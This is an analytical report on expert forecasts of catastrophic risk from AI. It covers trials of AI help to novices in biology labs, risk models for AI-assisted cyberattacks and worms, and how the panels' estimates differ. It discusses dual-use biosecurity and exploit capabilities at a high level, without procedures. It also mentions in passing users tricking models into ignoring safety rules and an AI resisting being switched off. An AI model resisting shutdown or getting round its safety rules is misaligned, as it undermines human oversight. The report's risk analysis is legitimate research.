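| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 0.00094% | 5.8 |

The mean for AI is 22 times the geometric mean, but AI ranks first under all three rules because the answers about nuclear war also have a long tail. A ranking that holds under all three rules is more trustworthy than one that depends on a single rule. The Delphi study's ranking is based on averages and would be worth checking in the same way.

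### Noise or warning

Some high answers are probably mistakes. A person may write 50% to mean "I have no idea". On a different question in the 2023 survey, about the causes of AI progress, Grace and colleagues saw more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question. Even careful answers can vary from one day to the next. When Kauk questioned language models, about 46% of the variance among single answers came from repeating the question rather than from differences between models or their settings. The surveyed researchers were asked only once, so noise in their answers can't be separated from settled opinion.

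The tail of high estimates also appeared in the 2022 edition of the survey, in which a much smaller group of 149 researchers answered the general question. The standard deviation was 22.1 points, compared with 23 in 2023, and the interquartile range was 19 points both times. Random mistakes by a few researchers would be unlikely to produce such a close match, though a misunderstanding shared by many could.

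When the possible loss is extreme, high estimates can matter even if they are probably wrong. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk from autonomy in the invented example, and a government would pay for it if it removed at least one percentage point of risk. If the fifth expert is right, the safeguard removes 25 points. If one of the other four is right, it removes less than a tenth of a point on average. The safeguard is therefore worth buying if the fifth expert has at least about a 4% chance of being right. A government that relied on the median would reject the safeguard, in effect assuming that the chance is lower without anyone having discussed it.

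This reasoning has a weakness, since it gives a lot of influence to anyone who names a large enough number. In a panel of five, a person who says 100% adds 20 points to the mean whether or not they have a good argument, so the organisers could decide the result by choosing whom to invite. Dropping the highest and lowest answers before averaging would prevent this. In the example, it would leave autonomy at 0.23% and biology at 1.33%, but it would also discard the fifth expert's answer before anyone had asked for their reasons.

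It would be better to ask for those reasons before deciding how much weight the answer deserves. In any case, publishing the range of estimates alongside the pooled figure would show readers the disagreement that a single number hides. Adamczewski is very confident that showing the range of answers improves on earlier presentations of the survey, but has very low confidence that the median is a better pooling rule than the mean.

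### Weighting by past accuracy

Organisers could also give more weight to experts whose earlier forecasts were accurate. This works well for weather or elections, where outcomes come quickly and often. But an AI catastrophe has never happened, so nobody has a record of predicting one, and years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence about who is right.

Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.01%, and both start with equal weight. By the rules of probability, ten years without a catastrophe would raise the second expert's weight to only about 52%, and it would take roughly 70 such years to raise it to two-thirds. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to raise the first expert's weight.

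The alternative is to score experts on other questions. The 38 tournament questions that the Forecasting Research Institute has already checked cover subjects such as AI test scores, renewable energy and carbon capture. Weighting experts by their scores on these questions would favor those who understand how quickly technology advances over a few years. An expert could be excellent at that and still misjudge whether an advanced AI system would resist being switched off.

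## Biological capabilities: where biosecurity specialists agree and differ

Biosecurity specialists' forecasts depend partly on how much they think AI helps novices in the laboratory, and a trial in the summer of 2025 tested this. For eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on tasks like those needed to build a virus, about half of them with help from AI. Most of the 77 forecasters who predicted the outcome expected AI to help far more than it did. But learning the result changed their estimates of the danger only a little, which suggests that much of their disagreement was about something other than novices' laboratory skill.

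### Thirteen capabilities with similar effects

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biorisk study, an earlier survey, covered a wider range of capabilities. Its 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters considered thirteen that LLMs might have by early 2026. Of the experts, 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3% before assuming any of the AI capabilities. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Some other capabilities raised it by a similar amount, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

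These similar increases make the capabilities hard to rank. The institute's summary covers six of the thirteen scenarios and gives no quartiles, so it doesn't rank the full list or show how much the experts disagreed about each scenario.

When the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, their median forecast was 1.25%, slightly lower than for a high score on a written test. This is odd, because a test score should be weaker evidence of danger than the ability itself. The difference may be noise, since only 46 experts took part. But the experts may also have taken each scenario as a sign of wider progress in AI, as people can with any conditional forecast. If so, the thirteen questions partly measured the same belief.

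Most experts expected these capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But by April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team on the virology test, and LLMs had probably reached a second threshold, for long written answers about biological threats. An expert who stood by the conditional forecast should have moved from 0.3% towards 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed the 77 forecasters of the laboratory trial later that year, their median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was also 0.3%. This is a reason not to treat 1.5% as the experts' current estimate, though it doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the two panels had different members and slightly different definitions.

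The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. They considered two measures for the scenario in which half of non-experts could make influenza. AI companies would keep their most advanced models closed and stop users from tricking the models into ignoring their safety rules, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. With both in place, the median fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase. Mandatory screening would be a real change, because Righetti found in 2025 that government screening guidelines had no legal force and that companies' practices varied a lot.

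### The trial and the forecasts

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the laboratory trial to find out whether AI's high scores on written tests meant it could help novices do physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading LLMs, and the other 76 to use the internet without LLMs. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

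The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few for a precise comparison. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later combined results from all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through each task, even when it didn't finish. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a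 very large advantage, but it can't rule out a modest one.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare these results with predictions from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
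| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and virologists were furthest away, though the groups were small. But the virologists expected AI to make the smallest relative difference, and their ratio of 1.3 is close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated from all the tasks. They seem to have mainly misjudged how hard novices would find the work, rather than how much AI would help.

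Forecasts of an actual outbreak varied far more. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident, would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Even among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the middle half ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably about things other than the novices' abilities, such as how many people want to start an epidemic and how often laboratories have serious accidents.

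Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of forecasts became notably narrower, but participants had seen one another's predictions as well as the results, so either could have caused the narrowing.

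The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. This fivefold uplift roughly doubled their median outbreak forecast, from 0.3% to 0.7%. One simple explanation is that novices account for only part of the risk. If the risk from novices grew fivefold and all other risk stayed the same, novices would have to account for about a third of the original risk to produce this increase. When the forecasters assumed that half of the participants succeeded, the median was 1.3%, which implies a similar share. These are medians, so few individuals may have reasoned this way, but the figures suggest that forecasters saw laboratory success as one of several parts of the danger.

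### Hands-on skill and written knowledge

Experts have long disagreed about how much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to write down. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to recreate a virus outside their specialty. Others thought most novices could do it with online resources and courses.

Specialists who consider the laboratory work difficult point out that published instructions rarely work perfectly in a new lab, and that students often need months to get an experiment right even under supervision. Others reply that many of the standard examples come from the 1980s and 1990s, and that methods have since become simpler and videos easier to find. In the 2025 biorisk study, the median forecast was a 0.8% chance that a science graduate could make influenza virus after three months of effort,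 and a 7% chance after a year. Even without the most extreme answers, the estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

The two sides may partly be talking about different skills. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques within weeks without supervision, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience offers weak protection, but they accept that expert judgement is a barrier where an attacker needs it. The remaining disagreement is about how often a basic procedure would fail in a way that only an expert could fix.

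The trial partly supports both sides. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and judging cell health by eye. Yet 55% of the internet group managed it, compared with 69% of the AI group. Most participants failed to assemble DNA, although part of that task was choosing the right materials and method, which people could do at a computer.

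Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined why that task went so badly. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 had completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The participants' notebooks suggested otherwise, because many people had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 who requested any materials, only 29 used both the right DNA and the right method in their last attempt.

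So 31 of the 48 people who requested materials and then failed had a faulty plan, and the other 17 had a workable one. If all 60 had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who had one, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The estimate of 25 is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, poor advice from the models seems to have mattered about as much as poor technique. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and would probably handle badly worded questions better.

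This reanalysis and the essay by Jia and colleagues share an author and come from the same biosecurity organisation, SecureBio, so they are best treated as one side of the debate. Still, the evidence from the notebooks is stronger than a general argument about how quickly people learn.

### Why two trials gave such different results

In another trial, AI helped novices a great deal. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with LLMs beat experts who had only the internet. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have scored higher with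 more time.

The sample was also less varied than the number of participants suggests. Ten people without science backgrounds did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without LLMs. The other 47 mostly did one coding task each.

The computer-based trial tested only whether people could produce correct answers, whereas people in the laboratory trial needed more than a correct answer to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that novices have a 10% chance of making a workable plan and a 20% chance of carrying it out, so 2% succeed. If AI raises their chance of making a workable plan to 40% but doesn't improve their technique, 8% succeed. With 75 people in each group, the expected number of successes would rise from 1.5 to 6, and a trial of that size could easily miss the difference.

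Low numbers can't be the whole explanation, because the combined estimate from the laboratory makes a fourfold benefit on a typical task unlikely. A benefit that large was impossible for some tasks, such as growing cells, where 55% of people succeeded without AI and even perfect help could only make success 1.8 times as common. Participants in both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching.

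A large relative improvement can also leave many answers wrong. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the computer-based trial, gives the accuracy as about 5% without LLMs and 17% with them. By those figures, participants with LLMs still got roughly five in six answers wrong. The questions were very hard, so this error rate is weak evidence about the reliability of everyday laboratory advice. But one wrong answer can ruin an experiment, and novices are less likely than experts to notice the mistake.

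Participants in both trials may not have got all they could from the models. In the computer-based trial, LLMs working alone often outperformed the novices using them, and in the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. In a post on the laboratory trial, METR (2026) suggests that such trials might underestimate what people could do after learning to use the models well. However, Hong and colleagues found that participants who used LLMs more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

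*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), an earlier sceptical paper, concluded that the information available from LLMs at the time did not meaningfully raise the risk of an attack beyond what the internet already allowed. It added that nobody is harmed until someone physically makes and releases a biological agent. The computer-based trial suggests that by mid-2025 LLMs gave novices much better answers than the internet alone, but the laboratory trial suggests that turning better answers into physical results was still difficult.

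Repeating the trial with newer models would help show how much of that difficulty came from bad advice. After seeing the first results, the median forecaster expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right about how much the advice has improved, those forecasts may be too low.

### Novices and trained attackers

Even a precise result for novices would cover only part of the risk. METR notes that the laboratory trial directly tested one kind of threat, and that it would be much harder to study whether AI helps teams of experts create something new. Researchers would have to recruit the experts, decide what counts as success on a problem nobody has solved, and handle more dangerous findings.

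Righetti's risk model shows why the distinction matters. It covers attacks by individuals and groups of up to five people that cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model leaves out practical obstacles such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. The figures below come from the model, except for the last row, which is the product of the rows above it.

| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates |
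|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory, before AI help | 20% | 1% |
| The same, with AI help | 40% | 11% |
| Would try in a given year, before AI help | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million |
| The same, with AI help | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Expected attempts a year by capable people, before AI help | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| The same, with AI help | 0.018 | 0.132 |

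Without AI help, the biologists account for more attempts than the graduates, even though there are far fewer biologists. With AI help, the graduates account for about seven times as many attempts as the biologists. An expert who doubts that AI can teach laboratory skills will therefore worry more about trained people and estimate a lower overall risk, even if they agree with Righetti about people's motives.

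Righetti estimates that AI able to coach people through both laboratory work and planning an attack would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without that help and 0.15% to 13% with it. The higher estimate assumes a trial has found that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus. Active Site's trial, of which Righetti was a senior author, found nothing close to that, even though it supplied the materials and split the work into separate tasks.

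Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their combined medians rose from 0.1% to 0.6% (90% range 0.1% to 3.3%). They had first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have pulled their answers towards the original estimates. Some still disagreed so strongly about parts of the model that their 90% ranges did not overlap. The experts also estimated that fewer people could make a virus with AI help despite practical obstacles. Their median was 350,000, compared with Righetti's 981,000.

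More capable attackers would not necessarily mean many more deaths. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if graduates' laboratory success rate rises from 1% to 10% and nothing else changes. They exceed 100,000 if one graduate in a million also tries to make a virus each year.

Righetti left out governments and larger organisations, so the estimates may be a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with these abilities. The model focuses on individuals partly because they are among the least able attackers today, so AI has the most room to make a difference. Larger groups may gain less from basic coaching but more from help with original research.

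Automation could eventually make this distinction less important. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments with DNA. A user needs less practical skill because the machines do much of the work. But people built the laboratory, restocked it and repaired some faults, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells. Turner points out that the AutoDNA work does not show novices could use such a system for anything dangerous.

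### Language models and biological design tools

The trials and most of the survey questions concern general language models. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes these from biological design tools, specialised AI systems for tasks such as designing proteins. Language models could make existing knowledge available to more people, while design tools could let skilled people create something worse than what already exists. An expert who worries most about the number of attackers would therefore test language models first, and one who worries most about the deadliest possible virus would start with design tools.

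Righetti's model shows how much this choice depends on the measure of risk. In a second scenario, AI also helps people find more dangerous viruses, which design tools might do. The table gives Righetti's estimates and the median estimates of the six subject experts.

| AI assistance | Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | Expected deaths a year, Righetti | Annual chance of an epidemic, experts | Expected deaths a year, experts |
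|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond today's | 0.15% | 2,000 | 0.2% | 5,000 |
| Laboratory and planning | 1.0% | 14,000 | 0.6% | 7,000 |
| Laboratory, planning and virus discovery | 1.3% | 52,000 | 0.8% | 68,000 |

Help with laboratory work and planning accounts for most of the increase in the chance of an epidemic, while help with discovery accounts for most of the increase in deaths. Discovery would therefore look like a minor concern in a survey that measured only the chance of an epidemic passing a fixed threshold. The order of the scenarios exaggerates the difference in deaths, because finding a deadlier virus matters more once many people can make one.

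Righetti and the reviewing experts agree fairly well on the final number of deaths but differ on how much each AI capability contributes to it. Discovery accounts for about three-quarters of the total increase in Righetti's estimates and almost all of it in the experts' medians. The experts thought coaching people to make known viruses would add little to expected deaths, perhaps because they also expected it to produce fewer capable attackers.

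The line between the two kinds of AI is becoming less clear. The 2023 paper raised the possibility that language models might operate design tools for people who lacked the training to use them. Lee, Worland and colleagues have since examined this for RAND in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute introduces a test, developed with SecureBio, of whether general coding agents can go further and recreate a specialised tool when its developers have published only part of the information about it. If agents become good at this, keeping a dangerous design tool private will offer less protection, and experts who consider the tools more dangerous than language models will have to count the ability to rebuild them among the dangers of language models.

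## Cyber capabilities: where security specialists agree and differ

Unlike biosecurity specialists, security specialists have a long record of real attacks and what they cost. The record helps them forecast ordinary cybercrime, but it helps much less with an attack large enough to count as a catastrophe. They disagree about who would launch such an attack, which skill AI would have to supply and how long defenders would need to catch up.

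### Forecasts that start from a record

The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion reported in 2022. In Wave 9 of its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the total would be in later years if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and if it was rapid. These are the median expert's answers.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
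|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The forecast for 2031 is 52% higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress, but both forecasts imply that cybercrime losses will grow more slowly than they have recently. Reported losses rose by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, while the forecasts imply growth of about 14% a year to 2031 with slow progress and 22% with rapid progress. Six more years at the recent rate would bring losses to about $87 billion, and the experts gave a one in four chance of $93 billion or more if progress is rapid.

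The forecasts for 2026 differ by $6 billion, even though the year was almost half over when the panel answered. The difference probably arose because some panellists took rapid progress by 2030 as a sign of what AI could already do.

### Four numbers for each attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. For each one, they estimated the yearly loss as a product of four factors:

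expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If AI raised all four numbers by half, the loss would be about five times as large, although no single change would look dramatic. In the model, an attack fails if any necessary step fails, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step.

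The researchers first used crime data, case studies and expert review to estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then asked what would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular problems from two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them.

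Nine of the 43 security experts approached agreed to join a Delphi panel. The panel covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses by organised criminals. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of test difficulty. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. The experts answered alone, discussed their reasons in a workshop run by superforecasters, and then answered again.

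To combine the answers, the researchers used Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates a result many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the computer picked one expert and drew every factor from that expert's range of answers. Averaging each factor across experts instead could produce a total that none of them believes. If one expert expects 100 successful attacks costing $1 million each and another expects ten costing $10 million each, both expect a loss of $100 million. Averaging their factors separately would give 55 attacks at $5.5 million each, or about $300 million.

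The nine experts agreed much more closely on the chance that each step would succeed than on quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they would do. Their answers on quantities also moved further apart as the test problems got harder. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But quantities also depend on things a hacking test doesn't measure, such as how many criminals would take up ransomware if it became easier. Better tests of AI's technical skill might therefore leave much of this disagreement unresolved.

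Some experts also judged their own uncertainty poorly. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert's ranges followed this pattern and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The expert with the lowest correlation was about as sure of unusual answers as of ordinary ones. One participant gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure, and an error like this can affect the result in a panel of nine.

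The combined estimate was heavy-tailed, as were the answers about extinction. Its mean was above the upper quartile, and the tail was heavier when the assumed AI was more capable.

### Simulated experts

Producing thousands of estimates this way would take too long, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different security specialists. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario to compare it with the human panel. Its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When they put both sets of answers through the full risk model, the increase in risk based on the humans' answers was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on Claude's.

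The simulated experts also varied less among themselves than the humans did, much as language models gave similar answers about extinction. They sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI system, though they had been told that it could do everything the weaker one could. Nobody knows the true values, so the humans may have been too pessimistic. But a study that used only simulated experts would have missed most of the disagreement, which was about quantities.

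In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss, most of all for phishing. The estimated loss fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off some of the high values and lowered the mean. The apparent fall may therefore have little to do with AI, which weakens the comparison between scenarios.

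No single one of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario, so the model provides little basis for naming one cyber skill as the most dangerous. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

### A worm that costs $10 billion

A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI, considers worms that destroy or lock data. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the two best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively in 2017.

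Both worms used attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked less than three months earlier. Halstead and Righetti call such code an "elite exploit". It gives an attacker extensive control over widely used software without the victim doing anything. They think the ability to develop it is the main bottleneck, because individual hackers often released worms before 2005 but largely stopped as security improved.

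The leak is good evidence that elite exploits help, but it suggests that getting them isn't the only obstacle. North Korea and Russia made the two worms. Thousands of less skilled hackers could have used the same leaked code, but none launched a major worm with it. They had only about three months before most users installed the patch, so they may have lacked time rather than ability.

The Forecasting Research Institute helped run a pilot survey between July 2025 and January 2026. Eight experts answered the first wave and four answered the second, with 13 superforecasters in each. The organisers recruited experts who were easy to reach, and participants had no chance to discuss their answers. Participants considered a future in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months, and anyone can obtain the AI without safeguards.

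On that assumption, the median expert gave a 41% chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, and the median superforecaster gave 15%. These were 3.5 and 3 times their estimates without the new capability, which implies earlier estimates of about 12% and 5%. The two groups agreed fairly well on how much the capability would multiply the risk, but disagreed more about how large the risk was without it. Both multipliers are fairly close to the fivefold increase in the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk study.

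Estimates of total worm damage in 2026 rose from $15 billion to $67 billion for the median expert and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the median superforecaster. Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures implausible because the record since 2009 suggests damage of about $1 billion a year. Part of the excess may come from extreme outcomes. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected loss.

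### Who would release it

Participants also estimated how likely each type of attacker would be to release a destructive worm if they could. For every type, answers across both groups ranged from near zero to more than 60%. The table shows the medians from the second wave. The last two columns give a rough chance of an attack within a year, calculated by multiplying these medians by the same groups' median estimates of ability, which assume no further progress in AI.

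| Attacker | Willing if able: experts | Willing if able: superforecasters | Attack within a year: experts | Attack within a year: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual professional hackers | 85% | 99% | about 0% | 0.03% |
| Teams of about ten, such as criminal groups | 60% | 90% | 0.03% | 11% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 57% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | 35% | 5% | 32% | 5% |

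Combining the rows gives a 38% chance of at least one attack for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. Those totals are fairly close, but the experts attribute most of the risk to the most capable states, while the superforecasters attribute most of it to criminal groups and less capable states. There were only four experts, so one different answer could change this difference. If the difference is real, the two groups would want different precautions. Keeping a powerful model away from the public could stop a criminal group, but would do little about a state that can already develop its own exploits.

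The authors themselves put the willingness of criminal groups at 4%, because such groups probably had the ability between 1998 and 2008 but never released a worm they expected to cause destruction on a national or global scale.

The way the model treats individual hackers may matter even more. Suppose AI enabled 25% of them to develop an elite exploit but didn't help with the rest of the work, which the median superforecaster thought 7% could manage. If the two skills are unrelated, 1.75% of hackers would have both. Because the model assumes that all attackers of one type are equally able, it would treat this as a 1.75% chance that any of them could build a worm. But the survey estimates that there are at least 10,000 such hackers, so roughly 175 of them could build one. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that the number of attackers should probably have been a separate part of the model.

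### Finding flaws and using them

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write code that exploits it, and AI has improved at these two skills at different rates. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser but produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos produced 181 working exploits on the same task. Before Mythos, a specialist could reasonably have argued that AI's skill at finding flaws helped defenders more than attackers, since defenders need only find a flaw to start repairing it.

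The survey came before this jump. The median superforecaster expected AI to give hackers the elite-exploit capability around 2030, and the median expert about two years later. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative. They found no reported exploit by Mythos that fully met their definition, but they could not rule out that a freely available model at Mythos's level with no safeguards would give hackers the capability.

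Even so, exploits are not the main constraint on every attack. Some reviewers of the worm study thought attackers might cause similar damage without an elite exploit. If so, a test for the ability to develop one would give warning too late. Espionage and attacks on infrastructure need a much wider range of skills than worm attacks do, so better exploits alone would help less.

### How long attackers stay ahead

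Specialists mostly agree that AI favours attackers at first. Experts surveyed for *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) expected attackers to keep their advantage while the gap gradually narrowed. The US think tank CNAS (2025) warned that attackers could gain a decisive advantage unless the government intervened.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation that makes no formal recommendations, attributes attackers' early advantage to the kind of work each side does. AI can reduce the steps and time an attacker needs to find flaws. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install repairs without breaking anything, which is harder to speed up. Nadya Bliss, a co-author, recalls in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that a sophisticated attack used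 to require a sophisticated attacker.

Defenders could eventually gain the advantage because they can see their own systems and could use AI to check and repair them continuously. The National Academies treat getting there as a task for the next several years. For worms, Halstead and Righetti expect a new model to raise the risk for only two weeks to three months, while users are still installing patches. They think defenders might start to benefit after six to twelve months, as software tested with AI replaces older versions.

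The two timescales are compatible if developers keep releasing new models. If each model gave attackers a three-month advantage and a stronger model arrived every four months, attackers would be ahead for nine months of every year. The balance between attackers and defenders also depends on the target, since a small business is much easier to break into than a classified government network.

The survey participants disagreed about what to do in the meantime. By both median estimates, either safeguards or a four-month head start for trusted defenders would be better than unrestricted release, but individual estimates of the benefit varied widely, and several people doubted that four months was enough. There is little evidence that could settle this. According to the National Academies, there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI performs attack or defence.

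### Money and lives

The two risk models count only economic damage, so neither shows whether a cyberattack could kill a million people. Murray and colleagues accept that attacks on essential infrastructure may kill people. But using software to destroy physical equipment has been difficult and expensive. The operation behind Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, cost an estimated $1 billion to $2 billion.

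A single worm might just cause enough financial damage to count as a catastrophe. Halstead and Righetti put the rough upper limit at $150 billion, based partly on an insurance scenario and partly on how much worse the 2017 attacks could have been. That would exceed the $100 billion threshold in the 2025 Delphi study, but it would not meet a threshold that counts only deaths. AI companies have disagreed about whether to include cyber among the catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind included it in their 2025 safety frameworks, while Anthropic left it out of its 2026 policy.

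Past cyberattacks provide little evidence about losses at this scale. NotPetya is the only precedent near $10 billion, and there is none near $100 billion. Even the costs of past worms are uncertain, with estimates for SoBig, a 2003 worm, ranging from $500 million to $65 billion.

Righetti's earlier equivalence of 12,000 deaths to $100 billion allows a rough comparison with biology. In that biological risk model, AI help with laboratory work and planning added about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion. The subject experts who reviewed the model estimated about 2,000 added deaths, or roughly $17 billion. The median security expert's estimate of the extra damage from worms, $52 billion, falls between these figures, while the worm study's own risk model adds only $1 billion to $10 billion. Either biology or cyber could rank first, depending on which estimates a government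 trusts.

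## How estimates differ by field, employer and forecasting record

A government deciding whose estimates to trust might start with who the experts are and how they came to be asked. In February 2026, a group of AI safety leaders gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 about the same kind of outcome from AI within 100 years, the median was 5%.

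### Safety leaders and AI researchers

The 59 leaders were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. Their mean answer was 34%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 14% to 50%. The lowest was 5%, the same as the median researcher's answer.

Part of the gap exists because the leaders' question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, while the researchers' covered only AI. One leader wrote that most of their estimate came from events such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. The leaders also answered more than two years later, when AI was much more capable.

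The gap between the means (34.1% and 14.4%) is smaller than the gap between the medians. In a group with equal numbers of leaders and researchers, the difference between the means would account for only about 15% of the variance in the answers. The rest would come from differences among leaders and among researchers, so a person's group is a poor predictor of their estimate.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, then gave them memos arguing for some of those ideas before asking their opinion. The organisers agreed that the event drew people with similar views, but thought many participants had answered before reading the memos.

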